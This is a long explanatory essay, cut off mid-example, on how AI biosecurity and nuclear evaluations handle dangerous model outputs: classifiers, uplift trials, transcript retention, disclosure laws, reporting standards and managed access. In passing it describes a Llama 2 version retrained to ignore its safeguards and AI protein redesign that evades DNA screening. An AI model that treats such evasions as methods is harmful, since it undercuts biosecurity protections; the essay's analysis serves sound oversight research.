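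After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA therefore gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, along with some example prompts. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, Anthropic used the examples to generate more than 300 synthetic prompts, and the NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had judged them correctly. The agency could do this without explaining why a prompt was dangerous or reading any real user's messages.

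Someone who obtained all the prompts with even the agency's bare verdicts could learn roughly which subjects the agency worries about, so that file also needs protection.

The substitutes also made the classifier harder to test. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it caught 94.8% of the harmful queries and raised no false alarms, while FedScoop gives an overall accuracy of 96%. If both figures come from the same test of about 300 prompts, roughly three quarters of the prompts were harmful and only about 70 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 70 harmless prompts could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 4%, or 40 false alarms per thousand innocent conversations. Most real users are presumably students, engineers or merely curious, so most conversations would be innocent.

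Axios also says that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If these were the same prompts, the figures overstate how well the classifier works. But Anthropic could also check it against its own users' conversations, and Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says that early results from real use suggest the classifier works well.

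The partnership is a promising model for other subjects in which a government knows things that a company doesn't. It suits a classifier particularly well, since the agency only has to say whether a prompt is worrying. Evaluating the quality of the model's answers would require experts to mark them, and the experts' corrections could be classified information.

### Participants

Participants keep what they learn in a study, even if evaluators close their accounts or take back their laptops. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, most participants learned to grow human cells. Universities commonly teach this skill, so the participants' learning it probably added very little risk. A trial that taught people a less common skill would be harder to defend.

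Participants could reach their assigned websites and models only on the study's laptops and phones. The researchers blocked email and messaging apps. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and they had to promise not to study the tasks at home. Software recorded which programs and documents they used and for how long.

Hong and colleagues present these rules as protecting the comparison between the two groups, rather than as security measures. They blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get outside help, and kept the internet group away from AI tools so that the groups would differ in only one respect. As a side effect, the rules would also have made it harder to send a model's answers out of the building.

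The trial by Zhang and colleagues had similar arrangements for similar reasons. Each benchmark had a code name to make cheating harder. The platform logged requests to the models, partly to catch anyone in the control group who used them. The researchers could not rule out that people used other models elsewhere, but thought it unlikely because most of those answering the written questions were hourly staff who worked on site and earned nothing extra for good scores.

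A rule against cheating may do little to prevent leaks. For example, a code name makes it harder to look up a benchmark's published answers and might mislead an outsider who saw a list of files, but a participant can still read the question on the screen. The log of requests would help investigators trace a leak, but it is also another copy of the sensitive text that someone has to guard.

The participants in this trial kept their notes in Google Docs, and Hong and colleagues stored participants' laboratory notebooks on Google Drive. Online documents help security somewhat because a manager can withdraw access at once and see who changed what. But the notes are then on another company's servers, where one wrong sharing setting could expose them.

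In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers who collected the data had no access to the answer keys, except those already public, and saw no results until collection was over. This was meant to stop them from influencing the participants, but it would also be worth copying for security, because one leak is less likely to expose both the transcripts and the answer keys if different people hold them.

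### Consent and screening

Zhang and colleagues relied on their participants' promise not to share the questions. Hong and colleagues obtained written consent from volunteers and told them they could leave at any time without losing pay for the hours they had worked. An ethics board approved the trial.

Consent of this kind mainly protects the participant. Protecting everyone else may require a promise that lasts after the study, and a participant who withdraws halfway has still read half of the answers. People can't give informed consent to a study whose purpose they don't know, but telling 150 strangers exactly why a task is dangerous would create an attention hazard. The best compromise is probably to explain the general purpose and the personal risks, but not which steps worry the experts most.

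Hong and colleagues advertised for volunteers at universities, on social media and at community events. Volunteers had to be adults with adequate English and almost no laboratory experience, and they had to be available for the whole study. The researchers excluded people who could not complete the safety training or refused to follow the rules. None of these criteria concerned a volunteer's background or intentions, although half of those accepted would use models with the safety filters switched off.

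Background checks may not have helped much. Suppose one volunteer in 10,000 has bad intentions, and a check catches 80% of such people but wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. Among 150 volunteers, the check would reject seven or eight innocent people and have about a 1% chance of catching someone dangerous. Screening would be more useful if the advertisement attracted people with bad intentions, as an open offer of unfiltered help with biology might. Screening also changes the sample, because people who pass a security check may differ from the people a study is trying to imitate.

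Another option is to recruit people who have already been vetted. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* drew its ten participants from the employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that presumably vets the people it hires. The paper describes the pilot's ethics approval and written consent, but no rules for handling ChatGPT's outputs. There was little need for such rules because the task was harmless.

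### Harmless substitutes

In a laboratory, the main protection is to choose a task that would be safe even if everything leaked. Hong and colleagues used bacteria and a virus that do not cause disease, and human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens. The last task involved measuring genetic material from an unrelated human hormone.

They also made the tasks "chemically and biologically discontinuous". Participants needed growing cells from the second task before trying the virus task, but the researchers supplied the DNA for the virus ready-made. Someone who completed all five tasks would therefore have practised the stages of a longer process without carrying it out from start to finish, and would have produced nothing dangerous.

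This protects very well against accidents and theft. It does less to limit what people learn, because they can apply a general technique to other organisms. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because the trial could not show whether a model helps with joining the stages, which may be one of the hardest parts of a real project.

The Los Alamos pilot had a different problem, which was that its task was safe but too easy. Its researchers list five qualities of a good task and put safety first, meaning that no hazardous material should appear even if a participant makes a likely mistake. A task should also be hard enough that almost nobody can do it without AI, since otherwise there is no room for a model to help. In the pilot, three of the five people with only the internet completed the task within two attempts, compared with four of the five who also had ChatGPT.

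One proposal is to make a safe task harder by limiting the time, withholding some materials or mislabelling samples. This would leave more room for improvement, but it might measure the wrong thing, because a model that is good at spotting a wrong label may not help with the obstacles that would stop a real attacker.

A written test about a dangerous organism can't infect anybody, and Ackerman and colleagues argue against using substitute organisms in such tests. Less public information exists about laboratory work with a dangerous, controlled pathogen than with a common laboratory bacterium, but there may be much more about the pathogen's history as a weapon. A model could therefore do better or worse on the real organism than on the substitute, and evaluators can't know which without testing the model on the real one.

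They are probably right about the accuracy of the test, but answers about a real pathogen are also the ones evaluators would most need to restrict. Ackerman and colleagues partly solve this by supplying versions of their prompts with blanks for the names of the bacteria and, in one version, the places. An evaluator can share the blank version fairly widely and let only a few people fill in the names and read the answers. Evaluators who only need to check the wording of the prompts can use a substitute for the real pathogen.

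### Funders and the advisory board

Funders rarely need to read a model's answers, but they may influence who else does. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised Hong and colleagues on the study's design, considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication.

Two of the trial's funders each had one representative on the board, which had ten members according to the acknowledgements. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose member firms include the developers of the tested models. Hong and colleagues say that funders were consulted on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. They don't say that funders had no authority over publication, which the board had to approve.

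Nothing suggests that the Forum's representative misused the position, and the trial's main result was hardly embarrassing for anyone. Including such a person also makes sense, because they may know about weaknesses in the models that the researchers don't. But a board that can stop publication for safety reasons could also stop it for commercial ones, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. A funder's representative could advise the board on risks and leave the vote to members with no stake in the result.

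## How long are outputs kept, and does deleting them help?

A study's files remain after its participants and graders leave. Evaluators then have to choose between deleting the files, which removes something that could leak, and keeping them so that somebody can check the work later.

The risk of a leak grows with time and with the number of copies. Suppose five people or computer systems each hold a copy of a transcript, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of leaking in any year. Over ten years, the chance that at least one leaks is about 40%. With a single copy it would be about 10%, and if the evaluators deleted that copy after a year, it would be 1%. These figures are invented, but deleting an output early can clearly reduce the chance of a leak if few other copies exist.

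### What evaluators lose by deleting

Graders make mistakes, and often nobody notices until later. Suppose one of the bakers in the sourdough study discovers a year afterwards that three of the 48 answer keys were wrong. If every question counts equally, those three are worth just over six percentage points, which in the worst case would erase the model's lead over the professional bakers. With the transcripts, the team can regrade the 30 affected answers in an afternoon. Otherwise they have to rerun the model, which may give different answers.

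Outsiders also need transcripts to audit a study. Charnock and colleagues point out that full transcripts can show whether a model did badly because it lacked the ability or because the evaluators tested it badly. Scores alone may not show this, since a refusal, a wrong answer and an answer cut off by a length limit can all score zero.

Old transcripts also help with comparisons. If a company replaces its auto-grader with a more generous one, next year's model may look better than this year's even if it isn't. A fair comparison requires running the new grader on both models' answers, so the company needs either the old transcripts or continued access to the old model to generate new ones. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that independent replication requires outsiders to have continued access to the same model after newer ones have replaced it.

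### Four ways to end a study

Evaluators can delete the transcripts after grading, but a second person should check the grades first, and the developer and any reviewers should have time to challenge them. Evaluators also need to decide whether to delete the graders' comments. If they delete the model's answer about the failing starter but keep the comment "Twelve hours, not 48", they still have the correct figure on file.

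A stricter option is to keep only scores. In the sourdough study, this would leave a table of 480 rows, each with a question number, a score, the date and the model version. If three answer keys turn out to be wrong, the team can still drop those questions and recalculate the average from the other 45, but it can't mark the answers again. If it kept only the overall average, it couldn't recalculate the average either.

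The third option is to keep the transcripts in encrypted form, with one named person responsible for them. It might work like this:

1. The team collects every copy it can find and removes anything an audit would not need, such as participants' names.
2. A program scrambles the files so that only somebody with the right key, a long random number, can read them.
3. The custodian keeps the key on a separate device, and a deputy holds a spare in case the custodian leaves or loses it.
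4. Anyone who wants to read a file has to give the custodian a reason, and the custodian records the request.
5. On a date set in advance, the custodian and a second person decide whether to keep the files or destroy both copies of the key.

Destroying the encryption key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in forgotten backups. Encrypting outputs is probably the best way to postpone a decision about deletion while keeping the ability to delete them later. Destroying the key does not affect copies that people made before encryption or after the custodian unlocked a file.

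Finally, the evaluators can hand the transcripts to a third party, such as a government institute or an auditor, under an agreement about who may see them and when. This prevents a company from quietly deleting embarrassing results, which an internal custodian might not be able to stop. But a third party that holds files from several companies is a more attractive target for thieves than any one of those companies.

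Evaluators can also keep a random sample and delete the rest. If an auditor checks 48 of the 480 sourdough answers and finds no grading errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. That is enough to show that the auto-grader broadly worked, but not to check a claim about the single best answer, which the team has probably deleted.

### The copies that survive

Deleting a transcript from the evaluator's computer removes only one copy. The developer and any other company whose service ran the auto-grader may also have logged the answer. Backup systems are designed to preserve deleted files, and many follow a schedule the evaluation team doesn't control.

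People make copies as well. A grader may have pasted a striking answer into an email to ask a colleague about it. A participant's notes may quote the model at length. The developer may have added the worst answers to the examples used to train the next model to refuse, and could keep them for years because they are useful.

If the evaluators in the earlier example delete their own copy but the other four remain, the chance of a leak over ten years falls only from about 40% to 33%. Before promising to delete anything, they should list everywhere the text has been and agree with the developer and any other company involved on when each will delete its copy. The list is much easier to make at the start of a study, before anyone has made copies.

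No agreement can make people forget what they have read. A grader who read 48 long answers won't be able to recite any of them, but may well remember which approach worked and which common mistake to avoid. Short corrections are especially easy to remember. Deletion therefore protects long, exact material, such as computer code or a list of quantities, better than it protects ideas.

### The files that researchers could remake in six hours

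In 2022, a small American company called Collaborations Pharmaceuticals faced an extreme version of this problem. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that the company had been asked to prepare a conference talk on how people could misuse drug discovery AI. For the talk, its researchers took an existing company program that proposed new molecules as possible medicines and changed it to look for toxic ones.

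Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that an AI drug-discovery model proposed about 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours. They observed that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

They were right about anyone who has the program and knows how to use it, because such a person could recreate the list in less than a day. Someone with neither would need longer, so deletion still offered some protection. Even so, the list was only a set of predictions. A thief would not have known which of the 40,000 were as toxic as predicted, or whether anyone could make them. If an expert had picked out the ten most plausible, there would have been more reason to delete that shorter list, because repeating the expert's work would take much longer than rerunning the program.

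According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company presented the result at a conference in Switzerland on emerging threats, and the researchers later briefed the White House's science office. These disclosures alerted officials to the problem but also revealed to others that the approach works.

Evaluators of language models are in a similar position if they delete the transcripts but keep the questions, the best prompts and the model. With these, an honest team can repeat the study and a dishonest employee can recover most of the deleted answers. So when deletion adds little security, it also tends to lose little evidence. When nobody can recreate the text, deletion removes more of the risk but permanently destroys the evidence.

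Rare answers are an exception. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question completely and correctly once in every hundred attempts, and the evaluators happen to get one of those answers. If they delete it and ask the question ten more times, they have only about a 10% chance of getting another. A wrongdoer with access to the same model would have the same difficulty, and might not recognise the right answer if it appeared.

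### What the law requires

Record-keeping rules in California, New York and the European Union limit what developers of the largest models can delete, but the rules mostly cover documents about a study rather than its raw transcripts.

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a transparency report with each new model. Companies with revenues above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

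A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

If a company's published report includes a sample answer from a biology test with half of it blacked out, the company has to tell readers something like "we removed technical details that could help someone cause harm" and keep the full answer for five years. It has no such duty for the thousands of other answers from the same test, because the report never included them. A company can therefore avoid having to keep an answer by not quoting it.

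New York's RAISE Act will soon impose the same rule. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the first version in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows redactions on the same grounds as SB 53 and sets the same duty to justify them and the same five-year retention period.

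The first version of the law went further. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a duty to keep material in enough detail for regulators and independent auditors to review it, and an annual outside audit. Companies might have had to keep at least some transcripts to satisfy an auditor. The amendment replaced the whole article, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law does not require third-party audits.

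New York's enforcement of the five-year rule may also be weak. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the punishable violations are failing to publish or report, making false statements and breaking one's own safety framework. They don't include failing to keep unredacted text. A company would therefore be easier to penalise for deleting transcripts if its framework promised to keep them.

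Both state laws also exclude from their definition of catastrophic risk any information a model outputs that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. A developer could use this exclusion to leave answers that restate textbooks out of its risk assessments. But a well-ordered set of instructions may not be similar in form to facts scattered over twenty papers, so supporters of the aggregation argument could reasonably claim that the exclusion doesn't cover the instructions.

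The European rules come closest to covering transcripts. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer sends a report on each new model to the EU's AI Office. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcript that materially affects how the developer understands a risk. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

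The second requirement matters more for dangerous answers. If ten of the 480 answers in a study were seriously worrying, five answers chosen at random would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The worrying answers would reach the AI Office mainly because the developer had judged them important.

The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises the code's retention rule as a duty to keep "detailed records" of safety activities for at least ten years. The code itself asks only for a detailed description of the evaluations, including their results and strategies, so a developer could write that description and delete most of the transcripts. But the AI Office may later ask for a larger number of random samples, and a developer that had deleted every transcript could not supply them without running the tests again. A cautious developer would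 therefore probably keep the transcripts.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | Minimum period | Does it cover raw transcripts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Information redacted from documents published under the law | Five years | Only passages that the developer redacted from such a document |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same | Five years | The same |
| EU code, evaluations | A detailed description of the tests and results | Ten years after the model goes on the market | Not expressly, but samples go to the AI Office |
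| EU code, serious incidents | Relevant information about the incident | Five years | Not expressly, but the records include a description of the outputs that led to it |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it may not undermine an outside evaluator's tests by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission. This could remove one of the surviving copies, the developer's log, though the evaluator would still find that hard to check.

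The code's detailed security measures mainly protect the model's parameters, and none deals specifically with stored transcripts. The code requires outside evaluators to have suitable information security but doesn't specify the details.

The three sets of rules put their record-keeping duties on developers. Under these rules, an outside evaluator that has not trained a large model can delete its own transcripts, although its contract or funder may require it to keep them.

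### When deletion reduces the risk

When outsiders cannot query a model, such as an unreleased helpful-only model, a transcript may be the only place they could read a particular answer. Deleting every copy then substantially reduces the risk from a thief who can reach the files but not the model. It does much less against an employee who can still query the model, unless the company also destroys the model.

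This protection may not last, because open-weight models could give an equally good answer within months. An answer that public models can't yet match is therefore most dangerous just after the study. Graders, auditors and regulators also have the most reason to read it then, so encrypted storage with a custodian suits that period better than deletion. By the time the audit is over, a public model may have made deletion pointless. Evaluators can check this by testing an open-weight model.

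Early deletion makes more sense for the few answers that would do extreme harm if they leaked even once and would still be hard to get elsewhere years later. Before deleting such an answer, the evaluators should have a second expert confirm the grade. They should also record what kind of help the answer gave, without the details, so that a later reader can understand the decision. A developer that has signed the EU code may first have to send the answer to the AI Office, which would still have a copy after the developer deleted its own.

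Deleting a public model's plain answers to ordinary questions achieves very little, since anyone can ask again. Evaluators also lose little by deleting them, as long as they can ask again too. This will remain true for an open-weight model. But a company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs itself, or retire the model, and an old transcript may then contain an answer the public can no longer get. Evaluators should review their stored files when that happens.

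Even when a model is public, an evaluator's file can contain information the public doesn't have. A model might answer a hard question ten times and be completely right only once. A beginner with those ten answers would have no good way to pick the right one, but an expert's marks would show which one it was. When the model is public, the marks and corrections therefore deserve more protection than the answers, and so does any prompt that gets past the safeguards. The evaluators could delete the corrections once the grades are final, and give the answers to one custodian and the marks to another.

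## How can findings be published and checked when outputs are withheld?

Governments and customers may act on a claim that a model is or isn't dangerous, so they have good reason to want to check it, even when the evaluators have locked up or deleted the transcripts. Much of the information they need is harmless to publish because it describes how the evaluators ran the test, not what the model wrote.

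### What a reader needs to know

Suppose the company in the sourdough study announces that its new model gives expert-level advice on bread. The table lists questions a sceptical baker might ask.

| Question | Can the company answer without showing any outputs? |
|---|---|
| What counts as expert level? | Yes: a score above the professional bakers' 55% |
| Which model did the team test, and with which safeguards? | Yes |
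| Who wrote and checked the questions? | Yes: two bakers wrote them and two others checked the keys |
| How precise is the score? | Yes: the team can give a margin of error |
| How hard were the questions? | Partly: the bakers' score helps, but a sample question helps more |
| Can readers trust the auto-grader? | Partly: the team can say how often it agreed with the baker who marked 48 answers |
| Would a baking book have done as well? | Only if the team tested people who had a book and no model |
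| Were the best answers really correct? | No |
| Could a beginner have followed them? | No, and reading them might not settle it |

For the last two questions, a reader has to see the answers or trust somebody who has.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's industry department (ISED) advises evaluators to be as open as they safely can about a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and their own conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. Anyone who knows the score and the number of questions can calculate this interval.

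When the test questions are hazardous, ISED suggests describing how the evaluators wrote and validated them, and perhaps inventing harmless examples. ISED also distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer should receive, as the Frontier Model Forum does in its three tiers.

### Chat logs on request

The simplest approach is to publish the conclusions, withhold the outputs and let readers apply to see them. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, an early study of open-weight models.

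At an MIT event, 17 people had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, while openly pretending to be terrorists. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to it, which they thought gave it about a 95% chance of failing to spread. The participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model. The normal version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the other, which outsiders had retrained to ignore its safeguards, nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained all the information they needed, though the researchers judged that one person came very close.

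The paper includes short extracts from some answers and a diagram of possible routes to the virus, with the key information blacked out. Gopal and colleagues left out the detailed chat logs, but readers with legitimate interests could ask the corresponding author for more of them, and the author would judge each request individually.

The researchers defined an information hazard as information that could cause significant harm and is not readily available elsewhere. But they wrote that public sources contain enough information to map out several routes to the virus, so it isn't clear that the logs met this definition. The researchers' best defence is a version of the aggregation argument.

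Critics complained that the study had no internet-only group. Every participant had both models and could also search the web, so nobody knows how much they would have learned in the same few hours with a search engine alone. Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was already online. They agreed that it was, but argued that models make it easier to find and understand. That may well be true, but their study could not measure how much easier. RAND's exercise with models from the same year included internet-only teams and found no measurable advantage for the teams with models.

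| Claim in the study | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Removing the safeguards is cheap | Yes: the retrained version cost about $200 to make, and anyone could download it |
| The normal version refuses and the retrained one helps | Yes, by asking both |
| Several participants found key information | No: the checklist of key information and the logs were private |
| One participant came very close | No |
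| The retrained model can guide a user who spots its errors along a whole route in 30 minutes | Only by producing the same hazardous material again |
| Participants learned more than they would have from the web | No, and nor could the researchers |

An applicant also had to ask permission from the person whose work they wanted to check. According to the paper, Kevin Esvelt outlined the routes, wrote the checklist, helped test whether the model could complete them and drafted the manuscript. As corresponding author, he also decided on requests for the logs. This is normal for a small academic study, and nothing suggests that he treated anyone unfairly, but a critic he refused would have had no one else to ask.

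The critics identified the study's main weakness, the lack of a comparison group, from its description of the methods. Publishing the full chat logs would not have fixed this.

### What STREAM asks companies to report

STREAM, the reporting standard behind the steps of the sourdough study, is an attempt to give outsiders enough of this kind of detail. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. It applies to chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria, which cover:

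- what threat the test relates to, and what score would be reassuring or alarming
- how the team wrote and graded the questions
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards, and how it drew out the best performance
- the scores and their uncertainty
- how human experts did, or some other comparison
- what the company concluded, how long it had to think about the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed

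A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and no points otherwise. For the criterion on which scores would be reassuring or alarming, the minimum is to state whether the result could be strong evidence either way. For full credit, the report must give the thresholds, briefly explain them, and state whether the team set them before or after running the test.

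McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates average 60%. They treat a score below that as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it, because the test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

STREAM requires companies to show a sample question and answer, but lets them black out the sensitive parts as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues' own example leaves out most of the answer. Notes in the gaps give the number of steps removed and their approximate length, and a line underneath gives the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test.

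In the failing starter example, the published answer might read: "The cause is [REDACTED]. [Two steps removed, about 60 words.] Feed it every [REDACTED] hours." A reader could tell that the model had diagnosed a cause and given a schedule, which takes more than recalling a definition, but not that the schedule was wrong.

A company can also omit a detail from its report if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and says so in the report. The body then makes a public statement about the detail, called an attestation, and the company loses no credit for the omission. California's and New York's laws also let developers redact their reports, but they require a justification rather than an independent opinion.

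How much an attestation proves depends on what the attester checked. "We have received the prompts" shows only that the prompts exist, while "We reran 20 of the questions with these prompts and got similar scores" is evidence for the reported scores. Either statement could satisfy McCaslin and colleagues, who ask for an attestation "relevant to this information", so two companies could earn the same credit for very different levels of scrutiny.

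STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a company with a badly designed test can get full marks. The reasoning is that outsiders will then have enough information to see the flaws. But when an attestation replaces the details, only the body that wrote it can see the flaws, and readers depend on that body to mention them.

### How three reports compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time.

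Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no more than 23 can apply to a single benchmark. Sixteen of those 23 were each met at least partly by at least one report for some benchmark, and eight were met in full. Results for individual benchmarks were much less complete. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one benchmark, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

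Much of the missing information was harmless, and some was already public. Google compared Gemini's scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, it turned out that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and had perhaps matched them on the others. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

OpenAI tested o3 and an earlier model, o1, on an easier format of the Virology Capabilities Test, with one correct option per question, and reported that both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended format, which requires finding every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when OpenAI wrote its report, so OpenAI was not hiding anything. Even so, OpenAI could have added a sentence about the easier format to warn readers against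 concluding that the two models were equally capable.

Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons so briefly that readers could not tell whether it tested recall or planning. Publishing one redacted question would have helped. Companies could have filled all three of these gaps without publishing a dangerous answer, which supports Ho and Berg's complaint that companies leave out innocuous details too.

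No report met the remaining seven criteria, which include giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and saying what combination of evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may leave out sample questions for security reasons, and elicitation methods because they could help attackers or competitors. Security is a weaker reason for not saying what would have changed the conclusion, since a company can usually say what score would be alarming without describing any biology. Reed and colleagues think companies may find this last criterion hard to meet because they weigh many pieces of evidence together instead of following a fixed rule.

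All three researchers also helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. For most benchmarks, two researchers graded separately and then discussed their differences. They also invited the companies to object before they settled the results.

Nobody appears to have published a similar assessment of system cards from 2026, so it is unclear whether companies have changed how they report evaluations since STREAM came out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool for continuously monitoring public reports of AI evaluations, which might eventually make such comparisons routine. But its format is permissive and meant for evaluations in general, so it would not replace STREAM's specific requirements for chemical and biological evaluations.

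### Letting an outsider read the answers

Even with better reporting, readers must take a company's word for what its model wrote. McCaslin and colleagues give examples from other industries of how this can go wrong, including Volkswagen manipulating emissions tests and Merck obscuring worrying data about its drug Vioxx. One remedy is for an independent reviewer to read the outputs and publish a verdict.

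*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, so describing them would have helped attackers.

Anthropic therefore engaged outside security firms to check the findings. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November 2026 its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Six firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The firms try to reproduce each flaw before confirming it, which gives much better evidence than judging it from the report alone.

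The 94.2% figure may not apply to the other 31,590 candidates. The firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six, and Anthropic prioritizes the most serious flaws, so the rest could contain a larger share of false alarms. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings directly to the software's maintainers without the same independent check. It warns that the firms can make mistakes, and considers the number of repairs a more reliable but slower measure of impact. Maintainers had repaired 629 flaws by then.

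Biology has no equivalent of either check. A reviewer can run a program to see whether it crashes, but can't safely follow a model's instructions for a weapon to see whether they work, and nobody will later publish a fix that confirms the reviewer's finding. A review of biological outputs is therefore an expert opinion. Readers have to trust that the reviewer is competent and independent, and that the company showed the reviewer everything relevant. Published criticism of the company is a sign of independence. For example, MCNAIR's advice to Anthropic to expand its human-run evaluations is mild evidence that Anthropic did not control what its reviewer wrote.

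An outsider can also run a separate test without using the company's transcripts. ISED thinks that impartial bodies, including government institutes, are well suited to keeping secret sets of questions and testing models on them. A similar score on questions of similar difficulty supports the company's claim. A different score is harder to interpret, because the difference could come from the questions, the prompts or the safeguards.

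### Letting approved researchers in

Managed access lets more people test a claim than review by one appointed body does, because anyone can apply. One example is Microsoft's Paraphrase Project, which concerned the companies that make DNA to order and screen those orders for sequences that encode dangerous proteins.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether open-source AI software could redesign such proteins so that the screening missed them. The screening could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz's website, the researchers worked with four DNA companies to test and improve the screening software. They studied the proteins only on computers, so their results are about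 detection and do not show that every redesigned protein would work.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a disclosure process taken from software security, in which researchers keep a flaw secret until there is a fix. The researchers worked confidentially with partners for ten months and published only after DNA companies had widely adopted the fixes. Before publication, they consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so the work could be reproduced, while others wanted to reveal less.

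As a compromise, the researchers arranged for IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, to control access to the data and code, which they had sorted into tiers from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

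Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also release material when the risk subsides, another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes, and a Microsoft endowment pays for storage and administration. By comparison, Gopal and colleagues' offer of chat logs depended on one author having time to answer requests.

Managed access lets an approved researcher rerun the analysis and look for mistakes, which an attestation does not. Everyone else has to trust the approved researchers and the committee that chose them, which could turn away a critic because it thought their purpose unsuitable. A critic who is approved may find an error and then be unable to publish the evidence for it. Figures on how many people applied and how many were refused would help outsiders judge whether refusals are a real problem, but none seem to be public.

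The restrictions may also protect less than they appear to. Because the design software is open-source, a skilled person could produce new sequences without asking IBBIS, much as anyone with Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' program could have remade its list of toxic molecules. That person would still have to work out which sequences the screening missed. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiered access to the tools themselves. That could help with new software but not with copies that people have already downloaded.

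Evaluators of language models could adopt most of the IBBIS scheme, but they would find it harder to decide when to release the material, because no fix can make a correct and dangerous answer safe.

### Publishing a fingerprint

A cryptographic commitment lets a company prove later that it has not changed a document, without showing the document to anyone now. It uses a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of letters and digits, called a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its fingerprint, or to find two files with the same fingerprint.

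Suppose the sourdough company wants to prove that it chose its threshold before seeing the results. It could do this in five steps.

1. The team writes a note that reads "A score above 55% counts as expert level."
2. It adds a long random number to the end of the note.
3. It computes the fingerprint of the whole text and publishes that.
4. It runs the test.
5. It publishes the note and the random number, so that anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare.

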